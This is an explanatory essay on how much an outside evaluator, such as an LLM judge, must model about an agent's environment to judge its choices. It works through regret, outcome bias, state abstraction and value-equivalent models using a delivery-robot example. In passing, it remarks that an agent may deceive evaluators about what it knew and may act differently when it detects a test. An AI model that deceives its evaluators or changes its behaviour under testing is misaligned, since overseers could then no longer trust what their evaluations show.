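# How much an external evaluator must model about an agent's environment to judge its decisions

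## What does it mean to judge an agent's decision?

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a physician deciding whether to operate, a robot picking a route, or a program browsing the web for a user. An evaluator is anyone or anything that judges those choices without having made them. Hospital review boards are evaluators, and so are engineers who test AI agents. Often the evaluator is a language model that grades another model's output, in which case the literature calls it a judge.

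To judge whether a choice was good, an evaluator needs some idea of what would have followed from it and from the alternatives. That idea is an environment model, which represents what can happen when the agent acts in a given situation and how likely each outcome is. The model can be as detailed as a physics simulation or as simple as a single number. How detailed it must be depends partly on what the evaluator is trying to find out.

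### Agents, environments and value

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how to learn good behaviour from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts step by step with an environment, meaning everything outside the agent that its actions can affect. The state is the situation at a given moment, an action is what the agent does in it, and the reward is a number that measures how good that action is in that state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

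A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. In an MDP, the agent sees the whole state. Often an agent sees only part of it, as in Murphy's example of a maze where the agent sees only what is in front of it. This is called partial observability.

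Rewards arrive over time, and the return adds them up:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 1, which suits tasks of known length, a late reward counts as much as an early one.

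The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts in that state and follows that policy. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards; *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes it as the expectation of the return G given s and a. Judging a single decision mostly requires Q, because it allows different actions to be compared in the same state. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines regret, or sub-optimality, as the shortfall in expected return relative to an optimal policy. For one decision, regret is the Q of the best action minus the Q of the action the agent took, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. The same paper also allows regret to be measured against any baseline policy, which helps when nobody knows the optimal one.

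A small example makes these terms concrete. A delivery robot can take a bridge route, which lasts 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, or a road route, which always lasts 20. The robot cannot see the bridge from its depot, but it knows that the bridge is open with probability p = 0.9. The depot is the state, the two routes are the actions, and the reward is minus the number of minutes, with γ = 1 because a minute late in the trip costs as much as a minute early on. The bridge route takes on average

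10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p

minutes, which is 15 when p = 0.9. So Q is −15 for the bridge and −20 for the road. Choosing the bridge has no regret and choosing the road has a regret of 5 minutes. A robot that flipped a fair coin every morning would average 17.5 minutes, a regret of 2.5.

### A good decision can turn out badly

On one trip in ten the bridge is closed, and the parcel arrives 40 minutes later than it would have by road. The robot was unlucky on those trips, but it still decided well, because it had the right probability of a closure and took the route with the lower average delivery time. Decision analysts consider the distinction between a decision and its outcome elementary, but people find it hard to apply when they judge the decisions of others.

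Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decides on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students had all the information the physician had and were told to rate the quality of the thinking, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The ratings averaged 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Over seven matched pairs of medical cases, the mean gap was 0.70.

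Twenty students is a small sample, and because each of them saw both versions, many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore showed 692 people one version each. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The bias looks robust, since *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, used the same surgical case and found average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

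Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey distinguish information held by the agent, by the evaluator, or by both. If both know all the probabilities, the outcome adds no evidence about the decision. If the evaluator knows less than the agent did, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect a bad decision. It may be the best evidence available when the agent has a motive to deceive its evaluators about what it knew.

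An evaluator can also learn about the environment from an outcome. Suppose it thinks that p is either 0.9 or 0.7, with even odds. Its average estimate is 0.8, at which the bridge route takes 20 minutes, the same as the road. Then it sees that the bridge is closed. A closure is three times as likely if p is 0.7, so the odds shift to three to one in favor of 0.7 and the average estimate drops to 0.75. For the next trip, the evaluator is right to conclude that the road is better by 2.5 minutes. An evaluator who already knows that p is 0.9 learns nothing from the same closure and should not mark the robot down for it.

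Developers of AI agents have also had to separate how well an agent acts from whether it succeeds. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores an agent's process from 0 to 1 and, separately, its outcome as a yes or no. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full credit for process, even though the user gets nothing. *ClawTrack* (2026) documents the opposite case, a "lucky pass," in which an agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches and then stumbled on the answer. It earned a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38. Overall, process quality and task success correlated at 0.466, so either one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. A process score grades execution against a rubric, so it differs from expected value, but both are meant to keep luck out of the judgment.

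### Accepting, ranking and scoring

An evaluator may accept or reject a decision against some standard, rank the options, or score the loss by putting a number on the regret. These verdicts require different amounts of knowledge, and the robot's choice of route is simple enough to show exactly how much each requires.

The bridge is the better route when p is above 0.8, because 60 − 50p is then less than 20. The margin, which is the difference in value between the two routes, changes with the evaluator's estimate of p as follows.

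| Estimate of p | Average time by bridge | Better route | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (true) | 15 min | bridge | 5 min |
| 0.85 | 17.5 min | bridge | 2.5 min |
| 0.80 | 20 min | tie | 0 |
| 0.75 | 22.5 min | road | 2.5 min |

An evaluator who estimates p at 0.85 ranks the routes correctly but calculates a margin of 2.5 minutes when it is really 5. An evaluator who estimates p at 0.75 ranks them incorrectly and would send the robot by road, expecting to save 2.5 minutes a trip but actually losing 5. To rank the routes, an evaluator only needs to know whether p is above 0.8, and can get that right even with a poor estimate of p. Scoring the decision requires the value of p itself, because every error of 0.01 changes the margin by half a minute.

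How much an evaluator must know to judge whether a decision is acceptable depends on the standard. If the standard is "no slower than the alternative", the same threshold of 0.8 applies. If the operator demands an average of 18 minutes or less, the threshold rises to 0.84, and an evaluator who estimates 0.82 will rank the bridge first but wrongly reject it. The standard can also be simply whether the task gets done. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a test called policy verification, in which a language model has to predict whether a given policy will complete a task.

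The evaluator can reach all of these verdicts without knowing why bridges close. The cause could be ships, ice or repair work, but the formula includes only the probability p, not the cause. Some errors also leave verdicts unchanged. An evaluator who wrongly adds five minutes of loading time to every trip gets 20 minutes for the bridge and 25 for the road, but still gets the ranking and the margin right. The error would affect only the verdict based on the 18-minute standard.

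Researchers who build environment models for robots also measure ranking and scoring separately. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list both the share of policy pairs that a model ranks correctly and the average gap between its predicted return and the true return. They say the exact value may matter less than choosing the better policy when evaluating policies.

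### Forecasting what the agent will do

Predicting an agent's next action is different from judging it. After watching the robot take the bridge on fifty mornings, an observer can predict what it will do on the fifty-first without any idea of p. Knowing p exactly is enough to judge either choice, but not necessarily to predict which one the robot will make.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 499 episodes in which a coding agent, an AI system that works on software, had to find the files relevant to a reported problem. What the agent had just read best predicted its next move. When the agent turned to something it had not visited before, a predictor that used only the most recent tool output had the right target among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time. A predictor that used the structure of the agent's environment, in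 the form of a map of dependencies between the files, did so 5.8% of the time.

Judging a step instead requires estimating how the expected final result would have changed if the agent had done something else, with everything up to that point held fixed. This is in effect a difference between two Q values. He and colleagues tried to estimate it by restarting the agent from recorded points in its work and letting it continue. After 1,901 replays, which took 12.7 hours, the effects of single steps were still too weak to locate. Language-model judges that read the record of an episode still blame particular steps, and they shifted that blame systematically when they could see the later steps. Those later steps are consequences of the step being judged, so this mistake closely resembles the students' mistake about the surgeon.

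### The whole environment, or only what matters

One of two opposed intuitions about how much an evaluator must represent is that it needs an accurate model of the whole environment. Decisions have effects where nobody thought to look, and an evaluator who leaves something out has already judged, perhaps without noticing, that it does not matter. The robot's case is easy because somebody supplied p. If the bridge closes more often when the river freezes, p on a January morning differs from the yearly average. An evaluator who knows why bridges close can work out the figure for that morning, which the average alone does not provide. Even a model that is accurate on average may lead to bad judgments. Yu and colleagues point to a known problem with planning programs, which search a model for the best plan and so tend to choose plans for which the model is too optimistic.

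The other intuition is that an evaluator needs only what bears on the decision. Yu and colleagues argue that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that nobody can build one with finite capacity. Yang and colleagues give the example of two options worth 80 and 100. Estimating the better option's value at 200 is a much larger error than estimating it at 70, but only the larger error leads to the right choice. They also note that the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength after exploring less than 1% of the possible states. Value-equivalent models formalize the idea. They reproduce the true environment's value calculations for a stated set of policies and value functions, and may be wrong about the rest.

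Much of the disagreement is about how to identify "what bears on the decision". In the bridge example the answer is obvious, because the formula has one unknown. An evaluator of a coding agent or a surgeon has to work out which features of the environment could change the verdict, and it is not obvious how to do that without first modelling many features that turn out to be irrelevant.

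## Which features of an environment can an evaluator ignore?

An evaluator can treat two situations as the same if no option deserves a different verdict in one than in the other. Whatever distinguishes the two situations is then safe to ignore. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state this condition formally for language-model judges. They write w for everything an output has to respect, such as source documents or instructions, y for the output, and a(y, w) for whether y is acceptable given w. A map h replaces each w with a coarser description. The map is adequate if, for every output y,

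h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′).

An evaluator that receives only h(w) must give the same verdict in two situations with the same h(w), so if the correct verdicts differ, it is wrong in one of them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. That answer would have been right if the passages did not mention cost, but they gave a price per square foot, so it was wrong. A judge that cannot tell these two cases apart cannot reliably grade the answer. A judge can, however, treat differently worded sets of passages as the same if they support and contradict the same answers.

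How much the condition lets an evaluator ignore depends on the kind of verdict it must give. In the delivery robot's case, an evaluator that only ranks the two routes can treat all mornings with p above 0.8 alike, but one that scores them must distinguish every value of p.

Which features an evaluator can ignore also depends on the list of options. For example, p may be 0.9 on two mornings, one with a risk of ships and the other with a risk of ice. The bridge route averages 15 minutes on both mornings and the road takes 20, so if these are the only options, an evaluator can ignore the cause of closures. But suppose the robot can also leave three minutes late, by which time any ship has passed but ice has not melted. Leaving late and taking the bridge averages 13 minutes on the ship morning and 18 on the ice morning. Taking the bridge at once is still best on the ice morning, but on the ship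 morning it averages 2 minutes longer than leaving late. The evaluator then needs to know why the bridge might be closed.

### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage described a similar simplification in 1954, as part of a theory of rational choice. A later edition of his book, *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), defines a "world" as whatever a person is concerned about, and a state as a description of that world that omits nothing relevant. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can take that egg as the world, with two states, good and rotten. The state "the brown egg is rotten" then covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger world of twelve eggs, since each of the other eleven may be good or rotten.

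A smaller world of this kind ignores distinctions between states but does not leave any states out. The economist Dietrich illustrates the difference with a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. A planner who does not foresee tsunamis has left out a contingency, while one who lumps all tsunamis together only has a coarse description. The merging condition can justify the lumping if the verdict on each site is the same for every tsunami, but it cannot justify the omission, because nobody has compared the missing state with any other.

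Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, treats two states as equivalent if and only if every available action has equal consequences in both. This is stricter than the merging condition. Five extra minutes of loading time change the consequences of both routes, but not their ranking or the regret. An evaluator who needs only the ranking and the regret can therefore merge mornings that Karni would distinguish. Karni also constructs the states from the available actions and their possible consequences, so discovering a new action splits old states into finer ones, as the late departure separated ships from ice.

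Savage saw no harm in principle in using a larger world than necessary. But using the largest possible world would mean choosing a policy for one's whole life in advance, considering every possible contingency, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan that way. People have to work with small worlds, but Savage could not give general criteria for selecting them and thought the selection might depend on judgment and experience.

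*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that economists have neglected the restriction of Savage's theory to small worlds. The theory assumes that people have already worked through the implications of everything they might learn, which is possible only if the world is small enough. Newton, for example, could not have been expected to consider that speeds close to that of light might not simply add together. Evaluators have the same difficulty, because they can use the merging condition to check a small world against a larger one they have already described, but not to find out what the larger one left out.

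### The good regulator theorem

A well-known result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, appears to show that a model is necessary. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator, which is anything that responds to a system in order to control the outcome, such as an airport's control tower. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule h, which assigns one response to each state.

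The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes randomised, in the same state, between two responses with different outcomes, then moving some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator has already minimised that entropy, so this is impossible. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always picking the same one.

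The rule h can assign the same response to many states, so it sorts the states into groups. Kumar and colleagues interpret these groups as the regulator's model, which only has to separate situations that call for different responses. They then apply this idea to judging by replacing responses with verdicts.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows much less than its title suggests. It shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, which would hardly be evidence that the agent models anything.

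For example, suppose the delivery robot can see whether the bridge is open. If it takes the bridge when it is open and the road otherwise, its trips average 11 minutes, but each takes either 10 minutes or 20, which gives an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If it always takes the road, every trip takes 20 minutes and the entropy is zero. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the optimal regulator takes the road every day and never looks at the bridge.

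Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem minimises the entropy of the outcome rather than its badness. This objection is convincing, so the theorem is weak support for any claim about what evaluators must represent. The merging condition does not depend on the theorem, because it follows from the fact that a single verdict cannot be right in two situations that require different ones. The condition is also modest, since it requires an evaluator to tell certain situations apart but not to predict how one leads to another.

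### Five ways to merge states

Reinforcement learning has a more detailed account of what an evaluator loses by merging states. A state abstraction maps the detailed states of an MDP to fewer, coarser ones. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges five kinds of abstraction in a hierarchy from finest to coarsest. The kinds differ in what states must have in common to be merged.

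| What merged states must share | What an evaluator can still judge |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities (bisimulation) | How events will unfold, at the coarser level of detail |
| The value of every action, under every policy that acts alike in merged states | The ranking and score of those policies |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | The ranking of all options and the regret of each |
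| The best action and its value | Whether the agent chose the best action, and whether that action meets a fixed standard |
| The best action only | Whether the agent chose the best action |

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) describes bisimulation as a division of states into blocks where, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. States in the same block can lead to different individual states, provided those states belong to the same blocks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, explains that rewards must match as well.

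Comparing variations on the robot's ordinary morning, when the bridge takes 15 minutes on average and the road takes 20, shows what is lost at each step down the table. With only the two original routes, bisimulation merges ship mornings with ice mornings if closures are equally likely and cause the same delay. It does not merge an ordinary morning with one on which a slow ferry replaces the bridge and always takes 15 minutes, because the ferry removes the one-in-ten chance of a closure. The next rule does merge these two mornings, because each policy has the same average time on both. That is fine for an evaluator who cares about average times, but not for one who wants 95% of parcels to arrive within half an hour.

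Now suppose the bridge route ends at a fork where a wrong turn adds 20 minutes. An optimal agent never takes the wrong turn, so each route has the same value as on an ordinary morning. An evaluator can merge mornings with and without the fork when judging the choice of route, but not when scoring a policy that takes the wrong turn and averages 35 minutes. Roadworks that lengthen the road route to 30 minutes don't change the best action or its value, but they raise the regret of choosing the road from 5 minutes to 15. If light traffic reduces the bridge route's average to 12 minutes, the best action is the only item on the list that stays the same.

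The coarsest rule can also cause mistakes about earlier decisions. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews which of the five kinds keep the optimal policy optimal, and only this rule may fail to. Suppose an operator decides each evening where to park the robot. From the north depot, the bridge route averages 12 minutes. From the south depot, it averages 40, and the road takes 50. The bridge is the best choice from either depot, so the rule merges the two depots. An evaluator can still judge the robot's choice of route in the morning, but can no longer tell that parking at the south depot makes the trip 28 minutes longer.

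All five rules require exact equality. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that such rules help little when no two situations are exactly alike. They study approximate merging, which shrinks the model further but can lower the value of the resulting decisions.

### Testing relevance with a diagram

Checking whether states can be merged may require the knowledge of the environment that the evaluator hoped to do without. In a talk on when to ignore a feature, Jong and Stone noted that the existing test, whether states share the same one-step model, requires the true model of the environment. They also noted that discovering structure is harder than learning a policy. They looked for abstractions in easy domains and transferred them to hard ones. This can work well when the domains are similar, but a feature that never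 mattered in the easy domain may matter in the hard one.

An evaluator can use a causal influence diagram to test whether a feature can be ignored, without knowing any probabilities. The diagram is a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions, and the outcomes that matter. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before deciding.

In a diagram for the delivery robot, frost has arrows to the state of the bridge and to a thermometer reading. The state of the bridge and the choice of route both have arrows to delivery time. The robot observes the thermometer reading and the colour of its van, so both have arrows to the choice of route. The colour has no other arrows.

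An observation is requisite if it could still provide information about the outcome once the action and the agent's other observations are fixed. This is the case if at least one path between the observation and the outcome is open, whichever way its arrows point. A fixed node blocks a path unless two arrows on the path both point into it. A node where two arrows meet this way blocks the path unless that node, or something it influences, is fixed.

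The thermometer is requisite because an open path runs from its reading to frost, then to the bridge, and then to delivery time. The van's colour is not requisite, because its only arrow leads to the choice of route and both paths from there to delivery time are blocked. One goes directly from the choice, which is fixed, and the other goes back through the thermometer, which is also fixed.

Whether an observation is requisite depends on what else the agent sees. If the robot has a live camera on the bridge, it already knows the bridge's state, which blocks the thermometer's path, so the temperature no longer matters. An extra observation can also make a previously irrelevant fact relevant. Suppose that, instead of a camera, the depot has a warning lamp that lights up when the bridge is closed or when an engineer is testing the lamp. Tests have no effect on deliveries, but when the lamp is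 lit, knowing whether a test is under way is useful because a test would explain the light and make a closure less likely.

If an observation is not requisite, an evaluator can ignore it when ranking or scoring the options, whatever the probabilities are. A requisite observation may still make no difference to the verdict. A thermometer that moves the estimate of p between 0.85 and 0.95, for example, never changes which route is better. The test also requires a correct diagram. If the depot uses its red vans mostly in winter, colour is connected to frost, and a diagram without that connection is wrong.

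### The robot that takes the bridge only when its van is red

Suppose the robot takes the bridge when its van is red and the road otherwise, and the van's colour has nothing to do with the state of the bridge. An evaluator can judge each choice without knowing the colour, because taking the bridge is the right choice and taking the road wastes 5 minutes on average, whatever the colour.

Judging a policy, however, can require more knowledge than judging a decision it produced. Without the colour, the evaluator cannot forecast which route the robot will take on a given day or say how good its policy is in general. The policy's regret averages 2.5 minutes a trip if half the vans are red, the same as for a robot that flips a coin, but 0.5 minutes if nine in ten are red and 4.5 if one in ten is. The evaluator could work out a correct score for last month by averaging the regret over all of that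 month's trips, but that score would no longer hold if the operator repainted the vans.

The policy's score can change even more if colour is correlated with something that does matter. Suppose one morning in three is frosty. The bridge is open with probability 0.7 on frosty mornings and is always open on others, so the overall probability is still 0.9. The bridge route averages 25 minutes in frost and 10 minutes otherwise. Both the robot and the evaluator have a thermometer that reliably shows whether there is frost, so the colour still doesn't help in judging any single choice.

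If the depot sends out red vans on every frost-free morning and no others, the robot averages 13.3 minutes, the best any policy could do. If the depot sends them out on every frosty morning and no others, the robot takes the wrong route every day and averages 21.7 minutes. The robot follows the same rule in both cases, so an evaluator has to know how often each colour occurs together with frost to predict how well the robot will do.

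This is why the second row of the table covers only policies that act alike in merged states. An abstraction that merges red-van mornings with white-van mornings cannot represent what this robot does. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) describes the usual aim of abstraction as keeping the best policy in the merged environment about as good as in the original. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value of a given policy from data collected under another one, and that given policy may react to features the best policy would ignore.

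Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) argue in *AI in a vat* that a simulated world for testing an agent likewise needs to include only variables that affect the agent's actions, in enough detail to simulate how they change. For a simple robot, the simulation can omit quantum effects and places the robot cannot reach, but it must include the colour of the van. In a simulation with only white vans, the robot would always take the road, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it never uses the bridge. Signs that a test is under way can also affect an agent's behaviour.

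### Effects on bystanders

Colour affects what the robot does, but not whether its choices are good. Effects on other people can matter to whether its choices are good even when they don't change what it does. Suppose the bridge route crosses a path to a school, and on school days the robot holds up 40 pupils for half a minute each. The robot's reward counts only delivery time, which the pupils' delay does not affect. School days and holidays then have the same rewards and the same transition probabilities, so even bisimulation, the finest of the five kinds of abstraction, merges them.

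If a minute of a pupil's time counts as much as a minute of delivery time, the bridge route totals 15 + 20 = 35 minutes on school days, so the road is better at 20. An evaluator who wants to count the pupils' time has to include it in the reward before deciding which states to merge.

A test environment can leave out the pupils for a similar reason. In Rosas and colleagues' account, an ideal world model depends only on the agent's possible actions, the outcomes that affect the agent, and the statistical relationship between the two. If the robot does not detect the pupils and is not penalised for delaying them, they are not part of any outcome that affects it. A simulation without them could reproduce the robot's behaviour perfectly, but an evaluator using it could not see that the robot delays pupils.

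The theory allows bystanders to be included. Savage lets the consequences of an act include the well-being of others, along with anything else a person might care about. Ashby, in an earlier book that Kumar and colleagues quote, insists that before any regulation "we must know what is important and what is wanted". An evaluator who adopts the agent's reward without first settling this may ignore the pupils by accident. Watching the robot would not reveal the mistake, because a robot whose only goal is speed has no reason to act differently on school days.

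## When does a value-equivalent model give the right verdict?

An evaluator can make a model smaller by merging states, but it can also keep every state and let the model be wrong about what happens there. A value-equivalent model may contain such errors, but they do no harm because they cancel out in every calculation the evaluator performs.

### The Bellman operator

The calculation that a value-equivalent model has to get right is called the Bellman operator, and it is the basic step in working out how good a policy is. It takes a guess v at how good each state is and improves the guess by looking one step ahead. The new number for a state is the average reward of the policy's next action, plus the discounted old number for the state that follows:

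T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)].

Here A is an action drawn from the policy π, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over both. Repeating the step from any starting guess leads to the policy's true value.

Suppose the delivery robot needs 5 minutes to drive from the depot to the bridge. There it can find the bridge open, with 5 minutes still to go, a queue, with 10 to go, or the bridge closed, with 55 to go. In reality there is never a queue, and the bridge is open with probability 0.9. If v is minus the number of minutes still to go, the operator gives the depot, for a robot that takes the bridge, the number

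−5 + 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−55) = −15.

A model in which there is always a queue gives the same result, −5 − 10 = −15, even though it is wrong about everything that happens at the bridge.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if the Bellman update T_π[v] is the same in both for every π in Π and every v in V. A model that is value equivalent to the true environment can replace it in any calculation that uses only those policies and functions.

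### Why larger sets leave fewer models

Many other models also give −15. In the model, the bridge only has to be open nine times as often as it is closed, with a queue the rest of the time. For example, 45% open, 50% queue and 5% closed gives the same value as the true probabilities.

This changes if we add a second function, u, which is −1 when the bridge is closed and 0 otherwise. Applied to u, the operator gives −5.1 in reality, −5.05 in the model with 5% closures and −5 in the model with a permanent queue. Only the true probabilities give the right result for both v and u.

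In general, each new policy or function adds equations that a model must satisfy, so the class of value-equivalent models can shrink but never grow. The true model satisfies all the equations, so it is never eliminated. Grimm and colleagues show that once the sets of policies and functions are rich enough, only the true model remains, so an evaluator whose candidates don't include it is left with none.

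Adding a function to the set doesn't rule out any more models if the function is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. Policies are even easier to cover. With four actions, it is enough to have one policy for each action, which always takes that action, because these four can represent every possible policy.

Grimm and colleagues also calculate how fast the class shrinks when the rewards are known. Take an environment with 10 states and 4 actions. A model needs a probability for each of the 10 possible next states, for each of the 40 combinations of state and action. The 10 probabilities must sum to 1, so 9 of them are free, which makes 9 × 40 = 360 free dimensions in total. With m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, the number of dimensions left is at most

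|S|(|S||A| − mk),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 4 policies and 3 functions this is 10 × (40 − 12) = 280. So at most 280 of the 360 dimensions remain free.

This bound can be loose because it leaves out the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. If no weighted sum of the three functions is constant across states, that requirement adds a fourth equation for each combination of state and action. This leaves only 6 of the 10 probabilities free for each combination, or 240 dimensions in all.

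The formula multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions. With 4 policies, each new function lowers the bound by 40, and 10 functions bring it to zero. With one policy, 10 functions lower it only to 300. An evaluator cannot use a model fitted to one agent's policy to learn what the agent's untried actions would do, however many functions the evaluator checks.

When more than one model is value-equivalent, the evaluator can pick whichever is easiest to learn or store. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that suits the task, because it may be too small to reproduce what an observer would see but still large enough to compute the values in question.

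Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of training models of limited capacity on a grid of four rooms, a catching game and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Using data collected with random actions, they trained some models to be value equivalent and others to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible. Policies planned with the value-equivalent models did better, especially when capacity was tight. Fitting all transitions uses capacity on details that no value calculation needs, and it can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is within the capacity limit.

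### Matching only the values of policies

An evaluator usually wants to know how well a policy does and has no interest in u for its own sake. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the set of functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if, from every state, every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment.

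The models with imaginary queues all pass this test, because the bridge route averages 15 minutes in each of them. Adding more policies eliminates none of them, since the robot has no decision to make once it reaches the bridge. Many models can therefore satisfy proper value equivalence even when the set includes every policy.

Value-equivalent models can look very different from the real environment. Grimm and colleagues trained one on a grid of four rooms where diagonal moves are impossible. The model contained many diagonal moves, but they balanced out so that every policy had the right value. A model may also get irrelevant features wrong, such as the background of an image. It could have the robot's van change colour at random, as long as no policy in the set reacts to colour.

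The 2021 paper's main result is that a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment if the set includes all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. This is because some deterministic policy is always optimal, and if the model gives every deterministic policy its true value, the best one in the model is also the best one in the environment.

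With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the condition for all of them is not feasible. Even enforcing it for all of them would not guarantee the right value for an agent that randomises. They give an example with three states in which a randomising policy can go back and forth between two of them, which no deterministic policy can do. The model in this example has the right value for every deterministic policy but the wrong value for some that randomise.

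### A ferry that the model leaves out

An outside evaluator often builds its model from the records of one agent. Suppose the delivery robot has used only the bridge and the road, and the evaluator's model has the right average time for both. There is also a ferry, which always takes 12 minutes, but the model omits it because the robot has never used it.

A second robot arrives and takes the ferry. The evaluator's model has no answer, which is inconvenient but at least obvious. It is worse if the evaluator fills the gap with a guess. A guess of 40 minutes leads to these scores:

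| Route | True time | Time in the model | True regret | Regret in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 15 min | 15 min | 3 min | 0 |
| Road | 20 min | 20 min | 8 min | 5 min |
| Ferry | 12 min | 40 min | 0 | 25 min |

The evaluator gives the best decision the worst score. Although the model is exactly right about everything the first robot has done, the evaluator misjudges that robot too, because regret depends on the best route and the model has the wrong time for that route. The evaluator can still rank the bridge above the road and confirm that the bridge meets a standard of 18 minutes.

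Grimm and colleagues make the same point about planning. If a set of policies leaves out one deterministic policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, planning with a model fitted to the rest may produce a worse policy.

If the first robot has always taken the bridge, a model fitted only to its policy may also have the wrong travel time for the road. The evaluator would then know exactly how long the robot's trips take but couldn't tell whether it should have taken the bridge.

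Trying the ferry once or twice would solve the problem here, because nothing else depends on the choice of route. In longer tasks, trying every action in every state covers the policies but not the functions. The model is then sure to value a new policy correctly if that policy's value function is in the set of functions, or is a weighted sum of functions in it. But an evaluator may not know that value function until it has judged the policy.

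### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, a game-playing program published in 2020, is the best-known system that learns a model of this kind. Its predecessor AlphaZero was given a perfect model of the game, but MuZero learns its own. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not what the board or screen will look like. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some simplifying assumptions, this training pushes the model towards proper value equivalence, but only for the policy MuZero is following at the time.

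In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable such a model is for other policies. They trained 30 agents on balancing a pole, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages of training. They then compared the rewards each model predicted with those the real environment gave.

The models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data. Predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizons the models were trained on, which were 10 steps for the pole and the spacecraft and 5 for Breakout.

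The model was less accurate for other policies. From each sampled state, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of 8 actions for the pole task and 4 for the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error tended to be.

No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so the researchers also used each saved model to evaluate the same agent's policy from other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. For the pole and the spacecraft, early models were very inaccurate for later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where 5 steps may be too few for policies to earn different rewards. When the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

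An error in value does not always reverse a ranking, so these tests alone do not prove that an evaluator would reach wrong verdicts. A planning experiment comes closer to showing this. MuZero normally uses a learned policy to guide its search for good actions. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so the search treated all actions alike. The unguided search could find good actions with the true model, but with the learned model it did much worse on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. The policy had been guiding the search towards actions the model was accurate about.

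An outside evaluator has no such protection, because it has to judge whatever the agent does. If it keeps its old model after the agent improves, it is applying an early model to a later policy, which is where the errors were large, and it may judge a good new strategy to be a mistake.

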